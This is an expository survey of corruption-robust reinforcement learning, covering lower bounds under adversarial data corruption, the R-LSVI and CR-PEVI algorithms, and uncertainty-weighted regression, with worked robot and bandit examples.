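An adversary does the most damage to an offline learner by concentrating its false records on an action that is rare in the dataset. In their paper on offline learning, Zhang and colleagues derived the minimum loss that this attack forces on any learner in a linear MDP. Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), comes close to that minimum when the dataset covers every direction in feature space. When coverage is only partial, the guarantee is weaker and the learner must know the corrupted fraction ε in advance.

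### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

If an environment has 100 state–action pairs and the dataset has 10,000 records, the average is 100 records per pair, so at least one pair has 100 or fewer. If ε is 0.5 per cent, the adversary may replace 50 records, which can be half of the records for the rarest pair. With rewards of 0 or 1, 50 false rewards out of 100 can move that pair's average by 0.5.

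Suppose the dataset shows a reward of 0 every time for the rarest pair, and an average of 0.25 for another pair that has plenty of records. There are two possible explanations:

- The dataset is clean, and the rarest pair is worth 0.
- The rarest pair is worth 0.5, and the adversary has changed its 50 rewards of 1 to 0.

If the dataset is clean, the other pair is better by 0.25. If it is corrupted, the rarest pair is better by 0.25. The learner sees the same records either way, so whichever pair it chooses, it loses 0.25 under one of the explanations. If it chooses between them with a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.125 under each. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary can replace grows with it. In a million records, the rarest pair may have only 10,000, and the adversary can replace 5,000.

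With d pairs, the rarest makes up at most 1/d of the data, so the adversary can move its average reward by dε. The loss also grows with H if the learner can collect the same reward repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues use a tree-shaped environment for this part of the proof. In each state above the bottom level, half of the actions lead down to the next level and the rest leave the learner where it is. At the bottom, every action leaves it where it is. A tree with 25 states and four actions per state has 100 pairs and five levels. In an episode of 20 steps, the learner reaches the bottom with at least 15 steps left, so a wrong choice between two pairs there loses at least 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 in reward.

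By the theorem, for every algorithm and every data distribution there is a linear MDP in which an adversary can force a suboptimality gap of order dHε. The attack requires the rarest state-action pair to have no more records than expected and no more rewards of 1 than the adversary can erase. Each condition holds with probability at least 1/2, so with probability at least 1/4 the algorithm cannot distinguish the two explanations of the data.

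The bound holds even if the learner chooses the data distribution, as long as it does so without knowing the environment. The learner's best defence is to spread the records evenly, which still leaves only 100 per pair in the example. The attack changes only rewards, so trustworthy records of states and transitions would not lower the bound. The adversary does not have to read the dataset first, because it can identify the rarest pair from the data distribution alone.

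The factor d has no counterpart in robust mean estimation, where the best methods have an error that does not grow with the dimension. There, each sample measures all d coordinates, so corrupting a fraction ε of the samples corrupts only a fraction ε of the evidence on each coordinate. In a table of 100 pairs, each record gives the reward of only one pair. The learner therefore has 100 separate means to estimate, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 pairs at ε = 1 per cent, the adversary can replace every record of the rarest pair, and no useful guarantee is possible in the worst case.

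For online learning, the best lower bound known in 2021 was of order Hε, without the factor d. An online learner can dilute false records on a rare state-action pair by visiting it more often. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the factor d also applies to easier offline tasks, such as estimating the value of one given policy.

### The robust least-squares oracle

R-LSVI uses a linear regression oracle to handle corrupted records. The oracle receives N points (x, y), of which a fraction ε may be corrupted. In the clean data, x has length at most 1 and y equals x · w⋆ plus noise of variance γ². The oracle returns an estimate ŵ that satisfies two guarantees with high probability. Both omit constants and logarithmic factors, and poly(d) denotes some polynomial in d.

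The coefficient guarantee requires uniform coverage with constant ξ:

‖ŵ − w⋆‖ ≤ γ · poly(d) / (ξ√N) + γε/ξ.

The prediction guarantee holds for any coverage:

E[(x · (ŵ − w⋆))²] ≤ γ² · poly(d) / N + γ²ε,

where the average is over the clean distribution of x.

The coefficient guarantee limits the error for every possible x, including those that never occur in the data, while the prediction guarantee limits only the average error, so the error on a rare x can still be large. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5 per cent, for example, an average squared error of ε could mean an error of 0.07 on every point, or an error of 1 on one point in 200 and none elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point to several regression methods in robust statistics with guarantees of this kind, rather than designing such an oracle themselves.

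### R-LSVI, from the last step to the first

In a linear MDP, each step of value iteration is a linear regression of the kind that the oracle can handle, even when the estimated next-state values are wrong. A record with a false reward, a false next state or a false action is simply a false point in that regression. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Split the records at random into H equal parts, one for each step of the episode.
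2. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero, and start with h = H.
3. Give each record (s, a, r, s′) in part h the target r + V̂(s′), where V̂ is the estimated value at the following step.
4. Pass the features φ(s, a) and the targets to the oracle, which returns weights ŵ.
5. Estimate each action value as φ(s, a) · ŵ minus a bonus Γ(s, a). Clip the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can be worth.
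6. In each state, choose the action with the highest estimate, and use that estimate as V̂(s). Move to step h − 1 and go back to item 3.

The split keeps each regression independent of the values it uses as targets. If the same records had produced V̂, their errors would be correlated with it. The usual solution is to prove the result for all possible V̂ at once, which adds a factor of √d to the bound. Splitting avoids that factor but leaves each regression with only N/H records. Zhang and colleagues regard the split as a device for the proof and think an implementation can omit it.

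Unlike the bonus in UCBVI, which raises value estimates, this bonus lowers the estimate for actions with little data, since they may look good only because of a few false records. In the tabular case, the part of the bonus that allows for corruption is about H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the records.

In the delivery robot's original log, only 50 of the 1,000 trips go through the park. If ε is 0.5 per cent, the bonus is about 0.2 for each step of the road route and 0.9 for each step of the park route. If the recorded averages are accurate, subtracting these bonuses lowers the road's estimate from 0.60 to 0.19. The park's estimate falls from 0.72 to below zero and is clipped to zero, so the algorithm chooses the road. If the log instead had 500 trips by each route, the estimates would be 0.03 for the road and 0.17 for the park, and the algorithm would choose the park.

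Pessimism keeps the learner from overrating actions it has little data on, but it does not help the learner find good ones among them. On the original log, R-LSVI loses 0.12 per trip even if no records are corrupted.

### The guarantee under uniform coverage

When the data cover every direction, R-LSVI can set the bonus to zero. A standard lemma for value iteration bounds the suboptimality gap by 2H times the largest error in any action value at any step. The coefficient guarantee controls that error. The targets contain both the noise in the reward, of size σ, and the randomness of the next state's value, which lies between 0 and H, so γ is at most σ + H. The resulting bound is

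(σ + H) · H^(3/2) · poly(d) / (ξ√N) + (σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ,

up to constants and logarithms. More data shrink the first term but not the second. The bound is useful only when ε is below ξ, because otherwise the adversary can replace all the data along the least covered direction. If the oracle doesn't need to know ε or ξ, R-LSVI doesn't either.

At best ξ is about 1/d, and for moderate reward noise the corruption term is then of order H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but exceeds it by a factor of H². No policy can lose more than H, so H³dε is informative only when ε is below 1/(H²d). With 100 features and 20 steps, that means fewer than one false record in 40,000, whereas the lower bound rules out an informative guarantee only when about one record in 100 or more is false.

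### The guarantee under partial coverage

In the robot's original log, ξ is 0.0025, so an ε of 0.5 per cent makes ε/ξ equal to 2, and the bound for uniform coverage guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues get a guarantee from such data by combining the prediction guarantee with pessimism.

They first show that the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error at every state–action pair. Let Λ be the feature covariance matrix estimated from the dataset. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error at (s, a) by the oracle's overall error, of order √ε, times

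√( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

a quantity that is large when the data contain little along φ(s, a). The bonus is this product with the constants filled in.

However, the adversary can also falsify features, which distorts Λ. It can delete the few records along a rare direction, or insert fake ones to make that direction look well covered. Since features have length at most 1, replacing a fraction ε of the records changes the matrix by at most ε in any direction. Zhang and colleagues add ε to Λ in every direction and enlarge the bonus to allow for the remaining distortion. This is one reason the algorithm has to know ε.

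Because the algorithm never overrates an action, its loss relative to a comparison policy π̃ is at most twice the sum of the bonuses that π̃ would meet along its path. Bonuses elsewhere don't matter. The relative condition number κ bounds the average of the square root above along that path by √(5dκ). The corruption term in the final bound is

[ (σ + H)H + H²√d ] · √(dκε),

or about H²d√(κε) for moderate reward noise. Another term shrinks like 1/√N. The bound holds for every comparison policy with a finite κ.

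In the robot example with ε = 0.5 per cent, √(κε) is about 0.07 for the road policy and 0.32 for the park policy, both well below ε/ξ, which is 2. But the multiplier H²d is 20 even in this tiny problem, so the theorem's bounds are still too large to be practically useful here.

The corruption term scales with √ε instead of ε, so a hundredfold reduction in corruption shrinks it only tenfold. This is because the prediction guarantee does not rule out a large error on a few points, so the bonus has to allow for one.

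For online learning, Lykouris and colleagues had used the bonus Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), which is linear in ε. In the tabular case it equals Hε/ν, where ν is a state-action pair's share of the data, and it is tighter than the new bonus when ν exceeds ε. The table gives both bonuses as multiples of H for ε = 0.5 per cent.

| Share of the data ν | Older bonus, ε/ν | New bonus, √(ε/ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
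| 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 3.2 |

The older bonus can grow without limit when the features are not tabular. If the covariance along some direction is λ, a typical feature vector has a component of about √λ along it. The older bonus divides that component by λ, which gives ε/√λ and so increases as λ shrinks. The new one divides by √λ, which gives √ε for any λ. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a million three-dimensional feature vectors and ε = 1 per cent. With good coverage, the older bonus stayed close to the largest error an adversary could cause, and the new one was looser. As they reduced the data along one direction, the older bonus grew rapidly while the new one and the largest possible error stayed bounded.

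The new bonus also helps online. According to Zhang and colleagues, using it in the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues raises the tolerable corrupted fraction in linear MDPs from T^(−3/4) to T^(−1/2). Over a million rounds, this raises the number of tolerable corrupted rounds from about 32 to 1,000.

Since neither bonus is tight in all cases, they expected that a linear dependence on ε under partial coverage would require a third bonus. Ye and colleagues later obtained a corruption term linear in the budget by giving uncertain samples less weight, though in a model where the adversary acts during data collection. R-LSVI is still used as a component, for example in Mandal and colleagues' preference-learning method.

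### Why the learner has to know ε

With partial coverage, R-LSVI needs the value of ε or a close upper bound. Zhang and colleagues proved that every other algorithm has the same limitation. If an algorithm's suboptimality gap tends to zero on clean data whenever κ is finite, then for any ε up to 1/2 there is an environment with κ at most 2 where an adversary can, with probability at least 1/4, force a gap of at least 1/2.

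The proof needs only a bandit with two arms. Suppose the learner has 10,000 records, of which 100 are for arm 1 and all show a reward of 1. The other 9,900 are for arm 2 and average 0.5. The adversary may have replaced 1 per cent of the records, or none. Again there are two explanations:

- The data are clean. Arm 1 is worth 1 and is the better arm. It has only 1 per cent of the data, so κ for the best policy is 100.
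- The data are corrupted. Arm 1 is worth 0, and the adversary has changed all 100 of its rewards. Arm 2 is the better arm and has 99 per cent of the data, so κ for the best policy is about 1.01.

An algorithm that succeeds on all clean data with finite κ must choose arm 1 here, because the data may be clean. If they are corrupted, it loses 0.5 on a problem where the best arm has nearly all the data. Collecting more records in the same proportions does not reduce this loss. Knowing that the adversary corrupts either exactly 1 per cent of the data or none does not help either, because the learner still can't tell which.

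R-LSVI with ε set to 1 per cent makes the opposite choice. It subtracts a bonus of about √(0.01/0.01) = 1 for arm 1 and 0.1 for arm 2, so the estimates become 0 and 0.4, and it chooses arm 2. This is correct if the data are corrupted, but loses 0.5 if they are clean, a loss within its bound because √(κε) is then 1. Setting ε therefore means deciding how far to trust rare evidence, which one cannot determine from the data. The corruption term grows with the square root of ε, so a learner that assumes 4 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent only doubles that term.

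The result is compatible with the guarantee for uniform coverage, which doesn't require knowing ε. In the example, arm 1 has the smallest share of the data, 1 per cent. This equals ε, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. If arm 1 had 10 per cent of the data instead, the adversary could move its average by only 0.1. The same argument, with a recorded average of 0.55 and a true average of 0.45, would then give a loss of 0.05.

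An online learner can avoid the problem by pulling both arms equally often. Arm 1 then has half the data, so corrupting 1 per cent of all the data can move its average by only 0.02. The model-selection method of Wei and colleagues also relies on being able to choose which actions to try.

### Games and learned models

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to games in which one player tries to maximise the total reward and the other to minimise it. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. To check this, the learner needs data on what happens when one player deviates from the equilibrium and the other does not, as well as data on the equilibrium itself.

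Their algorithm calls the robust oracle twice at each step, once for a low estimate of the values and once for a high one. It then solves the game at that step under each estimate. They prove a lower bound of order Hdε, as in the single-player case, and adapting to an unknown ε is again impossible. The table lists the corruption terms of their upper bounds.

| Coverage | What the adversary may change | Corruption term |
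|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in the corrupted data | Whole records | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and deviations, in the corrupted data | Rewards and next states only | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and deviations, in the clean data only | Whole records | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| The same, with an extra assumption on the features | Whole records | H²d³ε |

Under uniform coverage, the term is H times smaller than Zhang and colleagues' H³dε. With 100 features and 20 steps, this raises the tolerable corruption from one record in 40,000 to one in 2,000.

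The other rows show that a dependence linear in ε is possible without uniform coverage if the recorded states and actions are reliable, in which case the adversary cannot damage the coverage. If the adversary can falsify whole records, Nika and colleagues recover the linear dependence only with the extra assumption and a higher power of d. The d³ε bound is smaller than the d^(3/2)√ε bound only when ε is below 1/d³, which is 0.1 per cent with ten features and one in a million with 100.

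A learner can also estimate a model of the environment and then plan with it. For this approach, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a corruption term of CH/(T · Cov), where C is the corruption budget, T the sample size and Cov a coefficient for uniform coverage. The term is linear in C, and a lower bound matches it up to a factor of H.

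### More features than samples

All the bounds of R-LSVI contain a power of d, the number of features, so they are not useful when there are more features than records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, studied this case assuming that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. Their adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of whole trajectories.

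With uniform coverage, R-LSVI still works if a sparse regression method replaces the oracle. The corruption term becomes H³s√ε/ξ, and d enters the bound only through logarithms. With the same feature scaling, the older bound is H³√d·ε/ξ. The new term is smaller only when d exceeds s²/ε, which is 2,500 for s = 5 and ε = 1 per cent. Below that threshold, the sparse method's advantage is that it needs far fewer records. Tran and colleagues suspect that the factor s√ε comes from a weakness in the available regression method, and that a better method would reduce it to √(sε).

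With partial coverage, the bonuses become too large. The error in ŵ involves at most 2s features, but the learner doesn't know which, so the bonus at each state–action pair has to allow for the worst set of 2s features at that pair. The worst set differs between pairs, so the bonuses add up to much more than they would for any single set.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each equal to 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, and s = 5. About ten features are active at a typical pair, and the worst set of ten contains nearly all of them, whereas any fixed set of ten contains only 0.01 active features on average. If all features are equally well covered, the squared size of the bonus is several hundred times larger than it would be if the learner knew the right set. In the formal example of Tran and colleagues, features are active half the time and the ratio is only two. They show that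 the standard proof fails, but not that every sparse version of value iteration performs badly.

R-LSVI needs a bonus at every pair because it chooses its policy after estimating the values. Choosing the highest estimate favours whichever actions the regression has overrated, so the proof has to exclude overrating everywhere. Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor–critic method, which fixes a policy before evaluating it:

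1. The actor proposes a policy.
2. The critic considers all sparse value functions that fit the data to within the regression error, and picks the one that gives this policy the lowest value at the initial state.
3. The actor makes actions with higher estimated values more likely, using the same exponential update as the natural policy gradient, and the process repeats.

The critic's estimate has to be pessimistic only about the current policy's value at the start of an episode. The method therefore needs no bonus at individual state-action pairs and does not have to choose a worst set of features for each pair.

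| Coverage | Regression method | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Efficient | H³s√ε/ξ |
| Partial | Search over all sets of s features | H³√(κsε) |
| Partial | Efficient | H³√(κs) · ε^(1/4) |

These are the first guarantees for partial coverage when features outnumber records, with or without corruption. They need more data than is usual in the field, because the part of the error that more data can reduce shrinks only as N^(−1/4). Reducing it to the size of the corruption term H³√(κsε) takes on the order of s/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 50,000 for s = 5 and ε = 1 per cent.

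Computation is a more serious obstacle. Even with the efficient regression method, the critic has to search over value functions that use at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for that search. If the critic drops this limit, the error grows with √d again. Tran and colleagues suggest that an efficient method may need further assumptions about the data distribution.

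## Giving less weight to uncertain samples

R-LSVI handles false records by passing each regression to an oracle that tolerates outliers. A second technique keeps least squares but gives less weight to any record with few similar records in the data, so that no single record can move the fit very far. It does not try to find the false records. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) developed this weighting for bandits in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. They used it to obtain an efficient algorithm for linear features whose regret has the form √T + C, which Wei and colleagues could not do.

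### The confidence radius

In a linear contextual bandit, the options change from round to round, as they would if the robot had a different customer on every trip. Each option has a vector φ of d features and a mean reward φ · θ, where θ is unknown. Elimination doesn't work here, because the same option may never come up twice. The adversary is strong, meaning that it acts after seeing the learner's choice. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) cites a 2020 result that an attacker can make a linear contextual bandit algorithm take any action the attacker chooses in nearly every round, with a total corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

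The standard algorithm for clean data is OFUL, which stands for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits. It estimates θ by ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over past rounds, plus λ on the diagonal. OFUL adds a bonus of

β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

to each option's predicted reward and picks the option with the highest total. The square root is the option's uncertainty, which in a table is about 1/√n after n samples. The multiplier β is the confidence radius, and it has to be large enough for the bonus to cover the error in the prediction. On clean data, a β of order √d is enough, and the regret is of order d√T.

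To see what corruption does to β, write the observed reward of sample i as y_i = f⋆(z_i) + u_i + c_i. Here z_i is the chosen option, f⋆ gives its true mean reward, u_i is noise and c_i is the adversary's change. The sizes of the changes add up to C. If f̂ is the least-squares fit, its squared error on the data, Σ(f̂(z_i) − f⋆(z_i))², is exactly the sum of three terms:

- fit: Σ(f̂(z_i) − y_i)² − Σ(f⋆(z_i) − y_i)²
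- noise: 2 Σ(f̂(z_i) − f⋆(z_i)) · u_i
- corruption: 2 Σ(f̂(z_i) − f⋆(z_i)) · c_i

The fit term is never positive, because f̂ fits the observed rewards at least as well as f⋆ does. The noise term adds only about d to the squared error, because positive and negative noise mostly cancel. The corruption term can be as large as 2C if all predictions lie between 0 and 1, because the adversary can choose changes that don't cancel. The squared error is then of order d + C, so β has to grow to about √(d + C).

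The worst case arises when the adversary spends its whole budget on an option with about C samples, which shifts that option's average by about 1. The same budget shifts the average of an option with 100C samples by only 0.01. But β multiplies every option's bonus, so the learner allows for an error of √C/√(100C) = 0.1 there, ten times too much. Over T rounds, these excessive bonuses lead to regret of order √(CT), the same form as Wei and colleagues' bound for their efficient algorithm. Zhao, Zhou and Gu used a cruder estimate of the corruption term, and their bound grows as dC√T.

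### A weight for each sample

The algorithm of He and colleagues, CW-OFUL, multiplies the squared error of sample i by the weight

w_i = min( 1, α / √(φ_iᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i) ),

where α is a threshold and Λ now adds up weighted samples. A sample counts in full if its uncertainty is below α. Above the threshold, the weight falls in proportion to the uncertainty.

Changing one reward by |c_i| adds at most |c_i| × w_i × (uncertainty of sample i) to the confidence radius. The weight w_i keeps the product of the last two factors at or below α, so the whole attack adds at most αC, whichever samples the adversary corrupts. With α = √d/C, this is √d, which is no larger than the allowance already needed for noise.

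For example, suppose the robot's log contains 99 trips by road and one through the park, and the two routes are separate directions in feature space. Let α = 0.1 and λ = 1, which acts like adding one trip with zero reward on each route. The adversary raises the reward of one trip by 1.

| Falsified trip | Weight | Uncertainty | Shift in the route's estimate | Addition to the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
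| A road trip | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The park trip, unweighted | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The park trip, weighted | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

Falsifying the park trip adds seven times as much to the radius as falsifying a road trip if the samples are unweighted. Weighting makes the two amounts equal, so the adversary gains nothing by targeting the rare route.

The drawback is that uncorrupted samples lose weight too. If the park trip really earned 0.8, the learner still largely ignores it. An online learner can make up for this because the park's bonus stays high, so the learner soon goes back. In this example, it needs about 180 park trips, instead of 99, before a new one gets full weight.

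The regret bound shows that this delay is affordable. The loss in any round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the chosen option. Over the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to about √(dT), as they do on clean data. In a round with reduced weight, the uncertainty equals w/α times its own square. A standard lemma says that the weighted squares add up to about d, so these rounds contribute d/α. Multiplying both sums by β ≈ √d and setting α = √d/C gives a regret of order

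d√T + dC.

No algorithm can achieve regret below order d√T on clean data, and Bogunovic and others proved that a loss of order dC is unavoidable even when the learner knows C. Later improvements to the worst-case bound can therefore only remove logarithmic factors. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, the bound is about 11,000. The earlier dC√T bound exceeds 1,000,000, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1,000,000 over that many rounds when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the best option in every round beats every worse one by at least Δ, the regret is also at most of order d²/Δ + dC.

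The method does less well when every reward is off by the same small amount u, which happens when the true rewards are only approximately linear. Then C = uT and the corruption term is duT, whereas algorithms designed for this case achieve √d·uT. He and colleagues left open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both problems.

### When the learner does not know the budget

CW-OFUL needs to know C to set α. Against a weak adversary, the wrapper of Wei and colleagues removes this requirement and keeps the regret of order d√T + dC.

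For a strong adversary, He and colleagues set α using a guess C̄ of the total corruption C. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, there is no guarantee. The natural guess is √T, because the second term is then no larger than the first. Over a million rounds, the learner can then withstand a total corruption of 1,000 without knowing C and without increasing the order of its regret.

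They also proved that this is close to the best possible. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can make its regret grow linearly with T. An algorithm with the best possible clean regret, d√T, therefore fails once C reaches about √T. Tolerating more corruption requires accepting more regret on clean data. With ten features, protection against a corruption of 10,000 means allowing a clean regret of about 100,000, when 10,000 would otherwise be possible. So not knowing the budget adds little regret against a weak adversary but a lot against a strong one.

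### Nonlinear functions and several steps

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, replaced the linear model with a general class of functions, such as neural networks. There is no matrix Λ in that case, so they define the uncertainty of sample i as the largest value of

|f(z_i) − f̂(z_i)| / √( λ + Σ w_j (f(z_j) − f̂(z_j))² ),

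where the sum runs over earlier samples and f ranges over the functions still consistent with the data. The ratio is large when two functions can agree closely on everything seen so far and still disagree about z_i. For linear functions it is essentially the square root used by CW-OFUL.

The number of features d gives way to the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of points in which each point is still a potential surprise, because two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier points and yet differ at that one. For linear functions it is about d. The regret for bandits is of order

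√(T · dim · ln N) + dim · C,

where dim is the eluder dimension and N, the covering number, counts how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. The proof needs a new step. A linear function divided by a weight is still linear, so the lemma for clean data carries over, but most nonlinear classes lack this property. Ye, Xiong and colleagues sort the samples into groups of similar uncertainty. Within a group the weights are nearly equal and cancel.

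In problems with several steps, the definition of C must also cover false next states. For a given episode and step, let g be any function that assigns each next state a value between 0 and 1. The Bellman operators of the true and corrupted environments each turn g into an action value for the current state and action. The corruption at that step is the largest difference between these two action values over all g.

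Suppose the adversary ensures that the robot finds the gate locked on one park trip. The probability of an open gate drops from 0.9 to 0, so the largest difference is 0.9, which occurs when g is 1 at the open gate and 0 at the locked one. The robot then gets no reward at the gate, but this adds no further corruption because a locked gate always gives zero reward. Under this definition, corruption includes the tampering but not its consequences later in the episode.

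The algorithm for MDPs runs optimistic value iteration with a weighted regression at each step. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, its regret in a linear MDP is of order

H · d^(3/2) · √T + H · d · C.

Wei and colleagues gave an additive bound of order H·d^(9/2)·√T + H·d⁴·C for an algorithm too slow to run. With ten features, both terms of the new bound are a thousand times smaller. With five steps per episode and a million episodes, the first term drops from about 158 million, far more than the learner could lose, to about 158,000.

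This was the first bound for general function classes in which C is added to the √T term rather than multiplying it. The algorithm is efficient only if one can solve the weighted regressions efficiently, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. The proof also assumes that the possible bonus functions form a class of moderate size, although each bonus comes from an optimisation over all the data so far. Wei and colleagues' method for general functions has a worse dependence on C, but it covers some classes whose eluder dimension is too large for this algorithm.

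### Weights for a fixed dataset

An online learner sets its weights one at a time, each from the weights before it. In a fixed dataset, every sample's uncertainty depends on the weights of all the others and on its own. Ye and colleagues therefore find the weights by iteration. They write the weight as 1/σ²:

1. Set σ² = 1 for every sample.
2. Compute each sample's uncertainty under the current weights. Set its new σ² to the uncertainty divided by α, or to 1 if that is larger.
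3. Stop if no σ² has more than doubled in this pass. Otherwise repeat the second step.

In the log with one park trip, the first pass raises that trip's σ² from 1 to 7.1 and the second raises it to 9.4. The iteration then stops because the second increase is only about 30 per cent. The road trips' σ² stays at 1. With further passes, the park trip's σ² would converge to 9.5, which gives the weight of 0.105 in the table above.

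The procedure always stops because σ² never decreases from one pass to the next and, as long as the functions take values between 0 and 1, can't exceed 1/(α√λ), which is 10 in the example. It never decreases because lower weights mean less effective data, which raises the uncertainties and lowers the weights again. The final values are within a factor of two of those given by the formula, which is accurate enough for the proof. If L is the weighted squared error of the fit, the corruption term is at most of order αC√L, whereas without weights it could reach 2C. Solving for L gives a confidence radius of order √(ln N) + αC.

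The full algorithm, corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration (CR-PEVI), works backwards from the last step as R-LSVI does. At each step it computes the weights, fits the action values by weighted least squares, subtracts β times the uncertainty and picks the action with the highest result. It uses all n episodes at every step instead of splitting them. In a linear MDP where the data cover all directions about equally well, and the total reward is at most 1, the suboptimality gap is of order

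H · d^(3/2) / √n + d · C / n.

Ye and colleagues adapted the lower-bound proof of Zhang and colleagues to show that a loss of order dC/n is unavoidable, so the corruption term can be improved only by logarithmic factors. On the scale of the previous section, with a reward of up to 1 per step, this term becomes Hdε if the adversary falsifies a fraction ε of the rewards, and H²dε if it also falsifies next states. The corresponding term for R-LSVI is H³dε under the same kind of coverage.

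(In the online bound, C is the corruption allowed at each step, and in the offline bound it is the sum over all steps. This is why H multiplies C in the first and not in the second.)

Part of the improvement comes from assuming a more limited adversary. This adversary acts during data collection, so the collector continues from any false state it introduces, and every recorded state and action really occurred. The uncertainties are therefore reliable, because they depend only on states and actions. They would not be reliable against the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, because invented park trips would receive full weight if there were enough of them. Ye and colleagues list changes to the distribution of state–action pairs as an open problem.

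Coverage is a second restriction. The general theorem requires only that the data cover the best policy, and its corruption term is C/n times a coverage coefficient. This works well in a table, where a state–action pair on the best policy's path contributes about C/(nν), with ν being its share of the data for that step. The park accounts for 50 of the 1,000 trips in the robot's original log, so a budget of 10 gives 10/50 = 0.2. This is the most an adversary could move the average, while R-LSVI's square-root form gives 0.45. With general features, however, the coefficient contains the weights, which depend on C. Ye and colleagues remove the weights from the bound by assuming that the data cover every direction.

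Two further assumptions are harder to check in practice. The first is completeness, which requires the function class to contain the result of applying the Bellman operator to every next-state value function between 0 and 1, even those outside the class. The second is that the learner knows C. When C is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest an α of order 1/√n, by analogy with the online guess of √T. If the analogy holds, the loss stays at the same order as with clean data for C up to about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 episodes.

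The same idea extends beyond squared errors. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* applies uncertainty weights to the likelihood of observed transitions, and one can weight the likelihood of preference comparisons in a similar way.

### UWMSG, a version for neural networks

Ye and colleagues also built a practical version in 2023, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG). It modifies MSG, an offline method that trains ten neural networks to predict action values and chooses actions using their average prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation. UWMSG also uses this standard deviation to measure each sample's uncertainty. It divides the sample's squared error by σ², where σ is a multiple of the standard deviation, clipped between 1 and 10. The full weight iteration would be cumbersome with neural networks, so UWMSG does only one pass.

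They tested it on standard datasets for three simulated bodies, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. For each they corrupted between 10 and 30 per cent of the recorded transitions in one of four ways:

- Random rewards: replace the reward with a random number between −30 and 30.
- Random dynamics: add noise to the next state.
- Adversarial rewards: reverse the sign of the reward and multiply it by 3 or 5.
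- Adversarial dynamics: shift the next state, within limits, to where a previously trained network predicts the lowest value.

UWMSG beat MSG in all twelve combinations of task and attack, over ten random seeds each. The table gives the average return over the four attacks.

| Task | MSG | UWMSG | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,177 | 3,471 | 195% |
| Walker | 943 | 1,712 | 81% |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,455 | 29% |
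| All three | 1,084 | 2,213 | 104% |

The paper's headline improvement of 104 per cent comes from the last row. It compares average raw returns across tasks with different scales, so the half-cheetah accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Two other offline methods, EDAC and SAC-N, averaged 630 and 607. SAC-N did slightly better than UWMSG on the half-cheetah with random rewards, but both methods failed almost completely on the hopper.

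Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between seeds. On the walker with random dynamics, for example, UWMSG scored 2,279 and MSG 2,123, with standard deviations of about 700 and 800. The researchers also tuned the multiple in σ separately for each combination, choosing among five values. This would be hard to do with only a corrupted dataset and no simulator for testing the resulting policies.

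The experiments also differ from the theory in how the data is corrupted. The researchers altered finished datasets and picked the transitions to corrupt at random, even in the adversarial attacks, where only the changes to each transition were adversarial. The theorems are about an adversary that concentrates on rare samples, which the experiments did not include. The experiments show that uncertainty weighting helps against large errors scattered through the data, but even then UWMSG's returns fell steadily as the researchers corrupted more transitions, and false next states did more harm than false rewards.

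## Why scalar-reward guarantees do not apply to preference data

R-LSVI and CR-PEVI both need a reward in every record, so neither can run directly on preference data. Wang, Liu and Jin showed in 2023 how to turn many preference problems with clean data into ordinary reward-based ones. When labels are false, the rewards inferred from them can be wrong in ways that the scalar-reward theorems do not cover. Changing a definition removes some of the resulting difficulties, but others let an adversary do more damage with the same number of false records.

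### Labels as regression targets

The regression oracle in R-LSVI needs a numerical target y that is linear in x, apart from noise. For a preference record, x can be the difference between the features of the two trajectories. The label, which is 1 or 0, doesn't work as y because its mean is the probability that the annotator prefers the first trajectory, and that probability isn't linear in x.

Suppose trajectory A is better than B by 4, and B is better than C by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer A to B 98.2 per cent of the time, B to C equally often, and A to C 99.97 per cent of the time. The reward difference doubles between the first comparison and the last, but the probability rises by less than 2 percentage points, so no linear function of the features fits all three probabilities.

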